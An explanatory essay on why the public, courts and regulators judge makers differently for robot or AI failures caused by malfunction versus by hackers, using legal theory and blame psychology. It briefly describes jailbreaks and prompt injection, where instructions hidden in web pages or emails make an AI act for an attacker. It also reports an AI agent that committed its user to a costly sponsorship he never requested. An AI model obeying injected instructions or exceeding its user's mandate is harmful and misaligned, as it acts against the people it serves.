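# Why autonomous failures and adversary-induced failures are judged differently

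## The two kinds of failure and the ways they are judged

Machines that work without close supervision, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), can cause harm in two ways. The machine's design or software may not suit the situation, or somebody may hack, deceive or deliberately misuse it. The public, courts and regulators often judge the maker differently in the two cases, even when the maker could have prevented either. Their judgements affect who compensates the injured person and which dangers makers have reason to spend money to prevent.

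Imagine a hospital that uses a wheeled robot to carry medicines. The robot misreads a corridor and knocks down a patient, who breaks a hip and loses $100,000 in medical costs and wages. Now imagine that the same robot causes the same injury to the same patient, but because an intruder used a software flaw the maker had left unpatched to command it to drive forward. In both cases, the maker skipped a $5,000 test that would have caught the problem. The first was a test of the sensors among crowds, and the second was a test of who can send the robot commands.

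Real robots come close to both versions. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists five flaws in the server that controls TUG delivery robots in hospitals. The worst, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, could let an attacker take control of the robots without logging in. HIT Consultant (2022), a health technology outlet, noted that an attacker could have crashed them into staff and visitors. Aethon, the maker, fixed the flaws in a new software version, and CISA knew of no public exploit. The autonomous case is a delivery robot in Tallinn that entered a crossing against a red light in October 2026. A bus driver braked sharply and up to nine passengers were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship Technologies, which operated the robot, attributed the error to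 night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

### The two failures and the cases between them

An autonomous failure is harm that a system causes by its own operation, without anyone trying to make it happen. An adversary-induced failure is harm that occurs because someone deliberately exploited, deceived, altered or misused the system. The distinction depends on whether a person intended to use the system to cause harm, regardless of how sophisticated the system is.

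Engineers have made much the same distinction under several names. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) separates "intentional failures", in which an active adversary tries to subvert a system, from "unintentional" ones, in which the system produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, uses the terms "accidental" and "adversary-induced". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers malicious use and malfunctions in separate chapters and places loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reserves "safety" for protection against unintended harm and "security" for protection against attack.

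The maker, the hospital and, in the intrusion, the attacker can all be blamed for the broken hip. The maker designed, built or supplied the robot, and the hospital is the deployer, the separate operator that put it to work. A deployer can contribute substantially to an intrusion. CISA told users of the TUG server to keep their control systems off the internet and behind firewalls, and a hospital that ignored this advice would have made it easier for an intruder to get in. Deployers also answer for autonomous failures. 方 (2026), in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, reported for the *People's Daily* that a court in Chaozhou, China, made a restaurant bear half the loss after a serving robot knocked down a running three-year-old and cut the child's brow. The restaurant could not show that it had met its duty to keep customers safe, and the child's guardian had also been careless.

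People also blame the AI system itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to unintended harm, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. No court can do that, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay. When the researchers explained this and asked the jurors to divide the fault again, they often moved part of the AI system's share to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed it.

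Many incidents fall between the two plain versions of the robot story. One example is a jailbreak, an input that a user crafts to make an AI model ignore its restrictions. Any resulting harm is adversary-induced because the user means to defeat the safeguards, but the developer built the safeguards that failed. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article on tracing fault in AI systems, ties the developer's liability to the quality of those safeguards. If a user deliberately gets around robust and reasonable safeguards, a court can treat the act as unforeseeable and outside the developer's liability, although the defence is not absolute.

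In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and these make the system act for the attacker. The person using the system may have done nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as an attack, but they add that a system is easier to manipulate if it checks inputs poorly or its model accepts them too readily. They regard those weaknesses as safety flaws, so the same incident can result from both an attack and a safety flaw.

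Ordinary users can cause harm without malice. At a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016, an exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "reverse", and a robot drove into a glass panel, whose fragments cut a visitor's ankle. The robot's face cover was open, which had switched off its obstacle sensors. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Both count as autonomous failures because nobody was trying to cause harm, although the term is awkward for the robot, which an employee was controlling.

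An attack may also only trigger a latent fault. If the hospital robot's brakes fail whenever two commands arrive together, a busy nurse could trigger the fault by accident and an intruder could trigger it on purpose. A single repair would prevent both injuries. The harm is adversary-induced when the intruder causes it, but the defect and the maker's omission are the same in both cases.

An injured person seldom has the evidence to tell whether a failure was autonomous or adversary-induced. 方 observes that video of a robot hitting someone cannot show whether it failed to detect a person or received a wrong command. The operating logs that could answer this usually belong to the company. Early public reactions may therefore rest on a guess about which kind of failure occurred.

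### Blame, liability and regulation

"Held responsible" can refer to at least three judgements. Public blame is what people think and say about a party's conduct. Legal liability is a court's decision that a party must pay or face punishment. A regulatory response is an official measure to control the danger, such as a warning, an order to repair or a ban.

These judgements can differ. Nguyen and colleagues cite survey research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. Regulators can act before anyone gets hurt, as CISA did over the TUG robots, but a patient can bring an injury claim only after being injured. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also logged the TUG flaws in its incident monitor because they posed a credible risk, though it knew of no harm (*Critical Vulnerabilities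 in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks*, 2022). A poll that finds the public lenient towards hacked companies is therefore poor evidence of what courts or regulators will do.

How bad an event seems is separate from how much of the blame people put on the maker. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, distinguish evaluating an event from blaming an agent for it. In their model, a person who detects that a norm was violated first looks for an agent who caused the violation, then asks whether that agent acted intentionally. If not, blame depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and could have. People may find a deliberate assault by robot more shocking than a navigation error and still blame the maker less for it, because they direct their anger at the attacker. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, reviews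 an experiment in which people blamed an agent more when that agent caused a harm than when someone else caused the same harm. Asking people how serious or outrageous an incident was therefore doesn't measure how much of the blame they put on the maker.

### The legal terms

The injured patient can sue for damages in civil court and wins if her case is more likely true than not. In July 2026, for example, KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported a suit by a parking attendant who alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down in 2023. A prosecutor brings a criminal case on the public's behalf, must meet a much higher standard of proof, and for most crimes must also prove criminal intent, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or purpose. Most disputes about makers are civil because a maker who skipped a check ordinarily lacks that intent in either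 version of the story, unlike the intruder who drove the robot at a patient.

A civil claim needs a causal link, which lawyers usually split into two parts. The first, cause in fact, is met if the patient would have escaped injury but for the maker's conduct. The skipped check meets this test in both versions. The second, legal cause or proximate cause, is met if the link is close enough to justify liability, and the two versions may differ on this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* finds no crisp definition of legal cause, only a family of formulas about remoteness, coincidence and foreseeability (whether a reasonable person in the maker's position would have expected this kind of harm). An act by someone else that comes between the maker's conduct and the harm is called an intervening act. If a court treats it as a superseding cause, the maker's liability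 ends. Lawyers have long disagreed over whether legal cause is a factual question at all. Legal realists regard it as a disguised judgement about responsibility, and *Proximate Cause Explained* quotes two of them who preferred the name "responsible cause".

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. A product is defective if its maker built it wrongly, designed it with an avoidable danger or sold it without an adequate warning. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness or intent, though a claimant suing over a product must still show the defect. Negligence and strict liability overlap in practice. In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a RAND study, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019) concluded that claims over hacked vehicles would depend, under either theory, on how foreseeable the attack was and what a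 less vulnerable design would have cost. They also expected that an owner who rejected an important security update might be liable.

A robot is plainly a product, but according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. He writes that ordinary negligence is the only form of this liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. He proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, as they already can in some product cases. This rule would help a patient struck by the robot unprompted more than one struck on an intruder's orders, because a robot that obeyed a command has less obviously malfunctioned. Two equally careless makers could therefore be treated differently only because carelessness is easier to prove in one case.

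Apportionment is the division of fault or damages among several responsible parties, usually in percentages. Suppose a jury in the misread-corridor case puts 70% of the fault on the maker and 30% on the hospital, and in the intrusion case puts 50% on the intruder, 35% on the maker and 15% on the hospital. The ratio of the maker's fault to the hospital's is the same in both cases, but the maker's percentage is halved in the second because the intruder takes half the fault. How much of the $100,000 loss the maker owes then depends on the rule in force, and Nguyen and colleagues set out the main ones.

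| Rule | Most the maker can owe, misread corridor | Most the maker can owe, intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $70,000 | $35,000 |
| Joint and several liability: the patient may collect everything from any defendant at fault | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $100,000 | $35,000 |

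These figures assume that the law lets the jury assign a share of responsibility to an intruder who may never appear in court. Under several liability, the patient would have to recover the missing $50,000 from the intruder, if that person can be found. The threshold rule magnifies the change because including the intruder reduces the maker's share to below 51%. A lower percentage in a verdict or an experiment therefore does not prove that anyone thought the maker was less careless.

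In a recall, the maker takes back, repairs or replaces a product already in use, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it. For software, an update may be enough. A recall removes a danger from the market but does not determine who pays for an injury that has already happened.

### When a difference needs explaining

A difference in how the maker is judged for the two kinds of failure needs explaining only if the maker's contribution, foresight and cost of prevention are similar in both cases. Otherwise, it may simply reflect a difference in fault. The injuries must also be similarly severe, because *Which Matters More* summarises earlier research as finding that observers judge more harshly when the victim's injuries are worse.

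The hospital robot example is designed to meet the conditions, provided the two accidents were also equally likely. Say that without the $5,000 check the robot had a 10% chance of breaking a patient's hip. The expected loss was $10,000, so the check was worth making. If the chance of a harmful intrusion was only 1%, the expected loss was $1,000, and on those figures a maker could defend skipping the security check. Treating the intrusion case more mildly would then need no special theory. Winkelman and colleagues expect courts to ask a related question, which is whether the vulnerability was known to have been exploited before.

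Equal cost is less likely outside an invented example. Lin and colleagues illustrate why with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors. It doesn't protect against an adversary, who can alter the message and recompute the number, so the sender needs cryptography and a secret key. Unlike a corridor, an intruder can adapt to a robot's sensors and look for whatever the last test missed. Real makers may therefore have to spend more to reduce the risk from attackers than to reduce the risk of accidents by the same amount.

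Where the conditions do hold, some evidence suggests that people would endorse equal treatment in principle. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports a study in which participants compared two people who acted the same way but got different results by luck, and 71% agreed completely that both deserved the same blame. For the maker, whether an intruder ever tries the door is also partly luck. The parallel is loose, because the scenario concerned harm to plants and because an intruder, unlike bad luck, is a person who can deserve blame. The rival explanations disagree about whether the intruder's guilt should reduce the maker's, and an asymmetry that passes the test could still be justified.

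The Tallinn crossing and the TUG flaws would fail the test as a pair. One led to injuries and the other to no reported injuries, and nothing suggests that reading a badly lit signal and securing a robot's control server cost the same or were equally easy to foresee. The brakes that fail on a double command come much closer to passing, because the defect and the repair are the same whether a nurse or an intruder triggers the failure, though the maker's reasons to expect each of them could still differ.

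## Explanations for the difference and what each predicts

If the maker's fault is the same in both hospital cases, something else must explain why people would judge the maker differently. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have offered at least five explanations. Most of these people were not thinking of hacked robots, so each explanation needs some extra argument before it applies to the misread corridor and the intrusion.

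### A deliberate act ends the search for a cause

One explanation comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985), in which the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked what judges mean when they call causation a matter of common sense. A fire needs oxygen, but people usually name a short circuit, a lightning strike or a dropped cigarette as its cause. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds two principles in Hart and Honoré's book. People pick out whatever was abnormal in the circumstances, and they give a special place to free, deliberate human acts.

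The argument about intervening acts is based on a distinction between making a harm possible and causing it. If one person makes a harm possible and another exploits the situation freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, people trace the harm to the second person's act and no further. In Hart and Honoré's phrase, the later act "negatives causal connection" between the earlier conduct and the harm. According to Summers, they thought this could be so even when the later act was probable.

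In the misread corridor case, nobody makes such a choice after the maker skips the sensor test. Hart and Honoré accepted that omissions can be causes, as when someone drives in the dark without lights, so the skipped test can count as the cause of the broken hip. In the intrusion case, the intruder finds the flaw, chooses to use it and means to hurt someone, so the maker's omission becomes a background condition, like the oxygen.

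Honoré later defended this limit on responsibility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that if responsibility passed freely through other people's choices, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and grant-givers who made it possible. People would lose the sense that their achievements and failures were their own.

Critics object that Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of ordinary English. Summers grants this but argues that later experiments support both principles, with refinements. Courts do not always follow the rule, which is a harder problem. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a critique of the theory in criminal law, discusses a police officer who fires at a suspect and kills the person the suspect is using as a human shield. The officer acts freely and deliberately, yet the shot does not end the suspect's responsibility for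 the death.

The theory also leaves another way to hold the maker responsible. Honoré notes that the law often holds people responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm, even when nobody would ordinarily say they caused it. The maker of the unpatched robot gave the intruder such an opportunity. Hart and Honoré's account therefore predicts more firmly whom people will name as the cause than who will have to pay.

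### Blaming the worst actor first

Hart and Honoré denied that ordinary judgements of cause depend on how we morally judge the people involved. The psychologist Mark Alicke argued that they often do. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), he found that people more often named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident if the driver was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary gift.

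Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, built this idea into a general model. People consider whether someone acted on purpose, how much the act contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the result. They also react emotionally to the event and everyone involved, and want to blame whoever provokes the strongest negative reaction. They then engage in what Alicke calls "blame validation", where they exaggerate that person's control, accept weaker evidence or look for facts that support the blame. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, add that blame validation can overwhelm people's tendency to forgive or make allowances.

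An intruder who drives a robot at a hospital patient is an obvious target for anger. On this model, people will exaggerate the intruder's part in the injury and see the maker's omission as minor by comparison. When the robot misreads the corridor on its own, there is no intruder to be angry at. Alicke argues that people prefer to explain harm by human conduct even when the evidence for it is weak, so they will probably blame the maker or the hospital. The worse the patient's injury, the more careless the maker's decision to skip the test will seem.

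But the model does not fix the total amount of blame, so blaming a hated attacker does not necessarily reduce the blame on anyone else. Alicke mentions the 1999 school shooting in Littleton, Colorado, after which media accounts blamed the police, school officials, the killers' parents and the dealers who sold the guns. A maker that had ignored repeated warnings about the flaw might also make people very angry. The model predicts leniency toward the maker only if people dislike the attacker much more, which makes it hard to refute unless researchers measure those reactions separately.

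### Foreseeability and control

A simpler explanation is that people blame a maker to the extent that it could have foreseen and prevented the harm. On this view, they blame it less after an attack only because attacks seem harder to foresee or stop, and the attacker's freedom and malice do not themselves reduce the blame.

Some legal scholars defend a similar idea, the "risk theory", which holds people responsible only for the type of harm their conduct made more likely. Honoré illustrates a difficulty with this theory using the example of someone who wrongly blocks a path, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. The person who blocked the path is responsible if the walker falls in, but most people would blame a passer-by who throws the walker in. The risk theory gives these answers only if being thrown into a canal is a different risk from falling into it.

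The hospital intrusion is easier to classify. A maker tests who can send a robot commands in order to keep intruders out, so an intruder's command is the danger that made skipping the test careless. American law allows for this reasoning. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, quote a draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US injury law, under which conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. In their example, Owen hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk, and Duncan then runs over Petra. They doubt that anyone would deny that Owen was careless.

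On this account, the difference should disappear once the two accidents are equally easy to foresee and prevent. It should reverse if the maker had received a report of the security flaw but had no particular reason to worry about the corridor.

This is hard to test if, as Alicke thinks, people adjust their estimates of foresight to fit the blame they already want to assign. Suppose participants blame the maker less for the intrusion and also rate it as less foreseeable. They may have blamed the maker less because the intrusion seemed less foreseeable, or they may have lowered the rating to fit their leniency. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling participants how likely each accident was and what the maker knew.

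### Betrayal by something trusted

People may also react to an autonomous failure as a breach of trust. *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) examines products that can cause the harm they are supposed to prevent, such as an airbag that inflates with lethal force or a vaccine that gives someone the disease. Consumers tend to accept less protection overall to eliminate a tiny chance of this kind of harm, which the paper calls "betrayal aversion" and attributes partly to emotion. Koehler and Gershoff found a weaker effect when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action.

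Applying this to blame requires assuming that people are angry about the broken trust as well as the injury, and that they direct the anger at the company that invited them to trust the product. Patients expect a hospital robot to help them. When it knocks one of them down unprompted, the thing they trusted has done the harm. In the intrusion, an outsider uses the robot as a weapon, and the maker's contribution is an omission, the failure to keep the intruder out. If the finding about omissions applies here too, the intrusion should feel like less of a betrayal.

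This differs greatly from the original evidence, which concerned choices people made before any harm occurred. A robot that carries medicines is also not a safety product in the way an airbag is. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people were less willing to take a risk when the outcome depended on another player's trustworthiness than when it depended on a chance device with the same odds and payoffs. That result does not apply directly either, because a robot is not another player and nobody had trusted the intruder.

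The prediction also depends on what people trusted the product to do. If a hospital bought a robot specifically to guard its medicine store and an intruder took control of it, the robot would have failed at its only job, and this might feel like a greater betrayal than a failure the robot caused on its own. The anger may be justified in either case. Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, accept that people often use moral rules of thumb but, as their title indicates, do not regard betrayal aversion as a mistake.

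### Harm that nobody seems to control

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that some machines will cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. He adds that neither the maker nor the operator can predict the behaviour of a machine that keeps learning while in use, because it changes its own rules in response to its surroundings, so nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so a "responsibility gap" remains.

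Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents only put the toy into use.

The intrusion leaves no such gap, since the intruder knew the facts and chose to hurt someone. The misread corridor might leave one if the robot had learned how to move through the hospital. But a cheap test would have caught the problem, so the maker had more control than Matthias assumes. He also concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling a machine without properly warning of its dangers.

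A further objection is that a maker does not need to predict each movement. It may not know which patient a learning robot will hit but still know that robots in crowded corridors sometimes hit people, and negligence depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Matthias replies that statistics cannot settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no mistake. This reply is weak for the hospital robot, because nobody expects a guarantee and a substantial risk to patients is reason enough to run the test.

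Even if Matthias is wrong about who deserves blame, ordinary people may feel that there is a responsibility gap. If they treat the injury as bad luck, they would blame the maker less for the misread corridor than for the intrusion, in which the robot obeyed a command and the unpatched flaw was an ordinary defect. They could instead fill the gap by blaming the maker, who would then receive more blame for the misread corridor. They could also shift blame to the victim or the user, as the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study often did.

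A theory that allows all of these reactions cannot explain any of them unless its supporters say in advance when each will occur. It does make one distinctive prediction, that people should react differently to a robot that learns than to one with a fixed program, even if both make the same error.

### The case for treating the two alike

Explaining why people are lenient does not show that they ought to be. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for a wrong they neither committed nor chiefly profited from but might have prevented. One example is an accountant whose client commits fraud. The robot's maker is in a similar position, because it decides how hard the robot is to break into.

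The legal scholar Robert Rabin developed the related idea of "enabling torts", in which one person's carelessness creates an opportunity for another's wrongdoing. Goldberg and Zipursky, who trace the idea to him, give as examples drivers who leave their keys in cars that are later stolen, hosts whose drunken guests drive home, and gun manufacturers whose marketing arguably makes it easier for criminals to get guns.

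The argument for equal treatment starts from the idea that liability is meant to prevent harm and compensate people who suffer it. In the hospital example, the maker could have prevented either injury at the same low cost. If the maker pays less after an intrusion, a patient who cannot collect from the intruder bears the rest of the loss, and the maker has less reason to test for intruders than for crowds.

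Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, proposed holding responsible whoever could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost. Strictly, that is the intruder, who could have avoided it at no cost by leaving the robot alone. The proposal supports suing the maker only because the threat of liability often fails to deter criminals who cannot be identified.

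Opponents reply that makers should not have to insure everyone against crime. Attackers choose their targets and how much damage to do, so a single flaw might let one person injure patients in hundreds of hospitals. The maker could face losses far out of proportion to its carelessness, and would probably raise prices to cover some of them. Opponents also object on moral grounds to making one party pay for what another chose to do. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that enabling a wrong can be careless, but they call the Restatement's embrace of liability for it "unfortunate" and propose a framework closer to existing doctrine.

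The insurance objection is strongest against strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a maker that ran the security test and took other reasonable care would owe nothing if an ingenious intruder still got in. The purpose of a safety rule also limits what a maker is liable for. Honoré gives the example of a law that requires factories to fence off machinery. Its purpose is to keep workers from touching the machines, so a worker harmed by the noise cannot rely on the law, even if a fence would have reduced the noise. A security test is meant to keep intruders out, so harm caused by an intruder falls within its purpose.

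It is harder to decide how much a careless maker should pay towards a loss that a criminal chose to inflict. Someone could think the maker was equally careless whether the system failed on its own or because of an intrusion, and still want the maker to pay less after the intrusion.

### Where the predictions conflict

The table compares the intrusion with the misread corridor, assuming the maker was equally careless in both cases, the injury was the same and the accidents were equally foreseeable. Total blame is the sum of the blame people put on everyone involved, and severity is how bad they think the event was. Several entries are inferences, because the original theories did not cover all three questions.

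| Explanation | Blame on the maker in the intrusion | Total blame in the intrusion | Severity of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deliberate act ends the search for a cause | Lower, even if an attack was likely | No clear prediction | No prediction |
| People blame the worst actor first | Lower if they dislike the intruder much more than the maker | Higher | Higher |
| Foreseeability and control | The same | Higher, because the intruder also had control | No prediction |
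| Betrayal by something trusted | Lower, unless people relied on the robot for security | No clear prediction | Lower |
| Responsibility gap, left open | Higher | Higher | No prediction |
| Responsibility gap, filled by blaming the maker | Lower | About the same | No prediction |

Four of the six explanations in the table predict less blame for the maker after an intrusion, so we would learn little about the cause of that result just from finding it. The explanations are easier to tell apart when an attack is highly foreseeable. If the maker knew that intruders were already attacking similar robots, Hart and Honoré's principle would still direct attention to the intruder's choice. If blame depends on foreseeability instead, the maker should get at least as much blame as it does in the misread corridor case.

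The robot whose brakes fail when two commands arrive together allows a similar test. Suppose a nurse and an intruder are equally likely to trigger the fault, and the maker knows this. Foreseeability gives no reason to blame the maker less when the intruder triggers it, but Hart and Honoré's principle does, because only the intruder means to exploit the fault.

An experimenter could test Hart and Honoré's principle against Alicke's model by varying the intruder's motive. In both versions, someone pays the intruder to injure the patient, but in one he wants the money for drugs and in the other for his daughter's operation. The act is equally free and deliberate in both, so Hart and Honoré's principle predicts that people will blame the maker equally. Alicke's model predicts that they will blame the maker less when the intruder wants drugs, because they will be angrier with the intruder.

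Severity ratings help distinguish Alicke's model from the betrayal explanation. If people find the intrusion more outrageous but blame the maker less, that fits Alicke's model. If they find the robot's own error more disturbing, the betrayal explanation becomes more plausible.

The way researchers ask about blame also matters. When people divide blame by percentage, adding an intruder lowers the maker's share, as it did in the jury's division of fault. Suppose that people instead rate each party separately from 0 to 100, and give the maker 60 in both cases and the intruder 90. The maker's rating is the same in both cases, but its share of the total, leaving the hospital aside, falls from 100% to 40%.

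## Experiments on harm done through another person's wrongdoing

Psychologists began testing parts of these predictions long before hospital robots could be hacked. Participants usually read a short story in which one person's conduct harms a victim through someone else's act. In some stories, a careless or malicious person acts first and another wrongdoer acts later, which puts the first person in a position like that of the robot's maker. In others, someone manipulates another person into doing harm, and the manipulated person resembles the hijacked robot.

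### When someone else acts last

An early test, Fincham and Shultz's *Intervening causation and the mitigation of responsibility for harm* (1981), used chains of events in which several people contributed to a bad outcome. Phillips and Shaw report in *Manipulating morality* (2015) that participants in that study put less blame on the people who had acted earlier when the last person voluntarily did something immoral that directly caused the harm. Hart and Honoré's principle about deliberate acts predicts this reduction in blame, but the result is weaker than their claim that a later act can cut the causal link altogether.

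*Causes, Enablers and the Law* reports three experiments on people who make a harm possible without causing it. Participants held these enablers less responsible than the people who caused the harm, and favoured giving enablers shorter sentences and lower fines. Total blame also grew with the number of people involved. If the same happens after an intrusion, the maker's percentage of the blame could fall without people blaming it less.

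Other researchers asked why a deliberate act attracts so much attention. Hart and Honoré imagined someone starting a fire by throwing a lighted cigarette into a shrub. Either a second person then pours petrol on the flames, or the wind fans them. They expected people to name the person with the petrol as the cause in the first case, and to trace the fire back to the cigarette in the second. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments on chains that mixed human acts with physical causes and ended in harm such as a forest fire. People preferred the voluntary acts as explanations.

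People may prefer a deliberate act to a gust of wind as an explanation for harm only because they think the act makes the harm more likely. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, tested whether this preference depends on how closely a cause and an outcome go together, or on whether the cause is enough to produce the outcome (its sufficiency). Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, report that sufficiency explained part of the effect of intentions. They read the 2007 experiments as evidence that probability does not explain all of it. An intruder's command is almost enough to make the hospital robot hit a patient, whereas a skipped security test harms nobody until an intruder turns up. This difference may explain some of the attention people pay to the intruder,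 without any special rule about free choices.

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked participants about both cause and blame, because choosing the main cause is a different task from blaming someone. In one of their stories, a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, the ambulance centre ignores the call, and the man dies. The researchers varied whether each party acted intentionally. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional ones, and rated later events higher than earlier ones.

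Phillips and Shaw point out that participants blamed the ambulance centre no less when the wife had meant to kill her husband than when she had made a mistake. The centre is a fair parallel for a maker that could have stopped an intruder, because its job was to prevent deaths and it failed to prevent this one. The parallel is weaker on timing, because the centre acted last, while the maker's omission comes before the intrusion.

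In a second experiment, Lagnado and Channon also varied foreseeability, which strongly influenced ratings of both cause and blame. A maker that had received a report of the unpatched flaw should therefore get more blame than one with no reason to expect an attack, even if the intruder acted just as freely in both cases. The researchers concluded that their results fitted Alicke's model better than a rival theory of blame.

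People sometimes blame the earlier person almost as much as the later one. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) reports an experiment adapted from a real murder case, in which Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. Ninety people in the UK rated each man's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. Ben averaged 91.0 for blame and Adam 83.4, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally consider small to medium. The gap in causal responsibility was wider, with Ben at 89.9 and Adam at 75.0.

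The researchers repeated the story with a new group and replicated only part of this result. Participants again rated Ben as more causally responsible, but the differences in blame and punishment were too small to rule out chance. Both differences reappeared when the researchers pooled 140 participants from the two studies, so the researchers suspect that the second group was too small to detect them.

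The second study also included a version in which Veronica survives with a leg injury that later causes a fatal fall. Participants rated both men as less responsible in this version, but the average ratings stayed above 75. They evidently thought the fall weakened the link between the attack and the death but didn't break it. But Adam is a poor match for a careless maker because he wanted Veronica attacked.

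Cushman (2008) found that another cause can reduce blame even when it has nothing to do with the person being judged. People were more lenient towards someone who tried and failed to cause a harm if the same harm then happened by independent means than if it never happened. Cushman also found that people judge whether an act was wrong mainly by the person's state of mind, while blame and punishment depend on causation as well. People could therefore think that skipping the $5,000 test was equally wrong in both hospital cases and still blame the maker less for the intrusion.

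### People manipulated by a third party

An intruder who hijacks a robot uses it to do harm, roughly as a manipulator uses a person. Phillips and Shaw asked whether people blame someone less for a wrong if a third party meant them to commit it. In their first study, 78 people recruited online in the United States read about industrial workers who raid a village during a food shortage, steal food and kill innocent people. The government had caused the shortage by destroying farm machinery and setting fire to food stores. In one version it did so on purpose to provoke the attack, and in the other by mistake while starting an economic programme. The workers faced the same hunger in both versions, and nothing suggested that they knew what the government intended.

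Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each party should be blamed. Blame ratings for the workers averaged 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned it, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings for the government rose from 5.05 to 6.27. On average, participants still blamed the workers when the shortage was planned, since their rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

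Phillips and Shaw tested whether the workers were blamed less because some of their blame shifted to the government. Using the original pair of stories and three more, they asked participants how far the third party had made the others act and, separately, how bad, wrong and blameworthy the third party was. Ratings of control statistically accounted for much of the reduction in blame, but ratings of badness did not. The same pattern appeared in a follow-up with 405 people.

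This counts against the idea that people go easy on the manipulated person because their anger is focused on the manipulator. It is weaker evidence that perceived control causes the leniency, because the researchers measured both perceived control and leniency and could not vary one while holding the other fixed. In an earlier study with 123 people, they also tested the reverse explanation, that people first decide to go easy on the workers and then see the government as more in control. That explanation only narrowly failed their statistical test.

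The last study, with 300 people, found no sign that a planned shortage seemed harsher than an accidental one, which would have given the workers a better excuse. Participants thought the situation pushed the workers equally hard in both versions, but when the third party had planned the result, they agreed more strongly that it had made the workers act.

In a related study of control, Martin and Cushman (2016) compared a person who chooses to do the right thing and accidentally causes a bad outcome with a person who is forced to do the same thing and causes the same outcome. People gave more punishment to the person who had chosen freely. Malice cannot explain the difference, because that person meant well.

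### What a manipulator has to do

Murray and Lombrozo broke manipulation into parts to find out which matter. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read one version of one of six stories. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast when a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a cup of coffee. The pill contains a drug that makes a businessman want to kill someone, so he jumps up and deliberately knocks the table over. Cedric hits his head and dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman decides he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

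Participants rated each party's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. The businessman meant to kill Cedric in both versions, but his average was 5.74 when the pigeon was involved and 3.52 when the tourist had drugged him.

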